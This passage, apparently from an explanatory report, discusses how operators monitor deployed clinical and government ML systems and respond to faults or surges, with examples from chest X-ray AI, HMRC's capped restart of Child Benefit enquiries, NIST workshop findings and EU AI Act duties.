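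Reviewing flags is much less useful when the rate has fallen. If the laboratory fault fills in healthy values instead of zeros, 24% of the remaining flags are right, compared with the usual 25%, even though the hospital misses more sick patients. To find this fault, the clinician has to look at patients the model did not flag.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose a permanent audit of this kind. They discuss letting AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law currently prohibits. This would end the usual comparison between AI and human readings, so they suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

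### Choosing a response

The operator often has to act before the cause is clear. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, found that engineers keep systems reliable by taking turns on call, returning to earlier models and adding rules that block bad outputs. The operator can also pause the system, cap the number of outputs, raise the threshold or have a person check each output before anyone acts on it.

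The table shows how many alerts would reach staff per 10,000 patients after the doubling. It assumes that the cap lets through a random 650 alerts, that the higher threshold removes half the false alerts and a fifth of the correct ones, and that any fault came from the latest release.

| Response | Prevalence rose: correct alerts | Prevalence rose: false alerts | Fault: correct alerts | Fault: false alerts |
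|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 853 | 447 | 160 | 1,140 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 650 | 427 | 223 | 80 | 570 |
| Raise the threshold | 682 | 224 | 128 | 570 |
| Revert the release | 853 | 447 | 160 | 490 |
| Check every alert first | 853 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

Reverting is the safest choice when engineers suspect a recent release, because it does little harm if the release wasn't the cause. It can also test whether the release was the cause. If engineers revert a random half of the servers and the rate falls only there, the release caused the problem. If they revert every server at once and the surge happens to fade the next day, the revert will seem to have worked even if it had no effect. Facebook's ranking surge, for instance, faded without a repair. McGlohon recommends making changes easy to revert, but reverting isn't always practical. An older version may not accept a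 new data format, or may bring back a security flaw.

Checking every alert looks ideal in the table only because the table leaves out reviewers' mistakes and time. At ten minutes each, 1,300 checks take about 217 hours, twice the usual amount, and delay every correct alert.

Raising the threshold is risky until someone has inspected the scores. If the fault gives the affected patients extremely high scores, a higher threshold will remove real cases among the other patients first and leave most of the false alerts in place. A random cap on alerts discards correct and false ones alike. Letting the highest scores through first is better if the scores are still reliable, but the fault may have made them unreliable.

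Whether to pause the model depends on how many false alerts a hospital will accept for each correct one. In a usual week the model produces about three false alerts for each correct one, so a hospital that chooses to run it presumably accepts at least that many. During the fault the ratio is about seven to one. A hospital that would accept up to five should therefore pause the model if it knows there is a fault, while one that would accept ten should keep it running until engineers repair it.

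Uncertainty about the cause makes pausing less attractive, because a pause during an outbreak would lose 853 correct alerts. The hospital willing to accept five false alerts should pause only if it is at least 92% sure of a fault. If it initially thought a fault and an outbreak equally likely, three or fewer correct flags out of 12 would make it that sure. But this calculation treats every false alert as equally harmful. Once staff can't keep up, they may miss correct alerts too, which was part of the argument for Michigan's pause in 2020.

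### HMRC's capped restart

A cap is most useful when labels are slow. The number of people a fault affects before anyone learns of it is roughly the weekly volume times the delay in weeks. In its busiest week of October 2025, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries into Child Benefit claims, and claimants had a month to reply. At that pace, it would have opened about 21,000 enquiries before the first replies were due. A cap of 50 a week would have limited that to about 200.

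The National Audit Office reports that HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week and raised it to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and HMRC phoned and texted claimants to ask whether they understood the new letters. HMRC also stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before they lose any money, so a false flag does much less harm than it did in 2025.

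Even at 50 cases a week, HMRC can estimate the share of wrong flags to within about seven percentage points once it has settled four weeks' worth. It also used the slow restart to relax an exclusion that was too cautious. It had initially left out everyone in Northern Ireland, but from April it included those who had traveled anywhere other than Ireland, because they proved about as likely to be ineligible as claimants elsewhere in the UK.

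The cap delays savings. HMRC estimates that the 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £2,500 each, so opening 50 enquiries a week instead of 5,000 postpones roughly £12 million of savings every week. At 100 a week, a rollout of the same size would take more than four and a half years. HMRC is letting a new working group decide when to raise the volume, based on how well the restarted scheme performs. Agreeing in advance on an error rate that would raise or lower the cap would make that decision easier to check.

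### Who is expected to monitor

No single senior official was responsible for HMRC's first rollout, and operational staff decided to drop the employment check without a formal risk assessment. Confusion about responsibility seems widespread. Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report for NIST (AI 800-4) drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked who should monitor AI systems and who should fix the problems that monitoring finds. One said it was unclear what "the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

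The report also describes two practical obstacles to the checks above: fragmented logs and a shortage of high-quality labelled data. Logs are often fragmented because different parts of a system run on different computers or belong to different companies. An operator may then be unable to match a shift to a release or split the rate by segment. Privacy rules can also prevent companies from sharing activity logs that contain personal data.

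Rao and colleagues collected these problems but did not measure how common each one is. An operator can reduce the logging problem by storing the time, score, threshold, model version and data source with every output, and by keeping a set of raw inputs to rerun.

Hospitals have been slow to set up monitoring. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in spring 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI, many because their projects were still at an early testing stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, after the fact. Statistical monitoring was rare, although four radiologists thought methods that need no labels could be a useful supplement.

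Several of the 16 doubted that colleagues would report errors consistently. One pointed out that some radiologists never click a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, and those who do tend to click it for errors and not for normal results. Such clicks can reveal a problem but can't replace a random sample. The 16 had experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring may have been even rarer in ordinary departments.

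Most of them thought the vendor and the hospital should share responsibility. This makes sense because a vendor knows about its own releases and can compare many hospitals, but only the hospital knows whether it has cancelled surgery or changed its laboratory. However, one radiologist reported that a vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring.

The EU's AI Act also divides the work. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 26 requires the organization using it to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Both duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and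 those built into regulated products have until August 2028. Raposo, a critic who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly bought the EU more time.

Chow and colleagues note that manufacturers of medical AI also have to monitor their products after sale, under both the EU's medical device rules and US FDA requirements. The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree on a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out how it may modify an AI device later without applying for permission again. Such a plan could speed up a repair if it covers the change in question, but the hospital still has to decide whether to keep using the device until the repair arrives.
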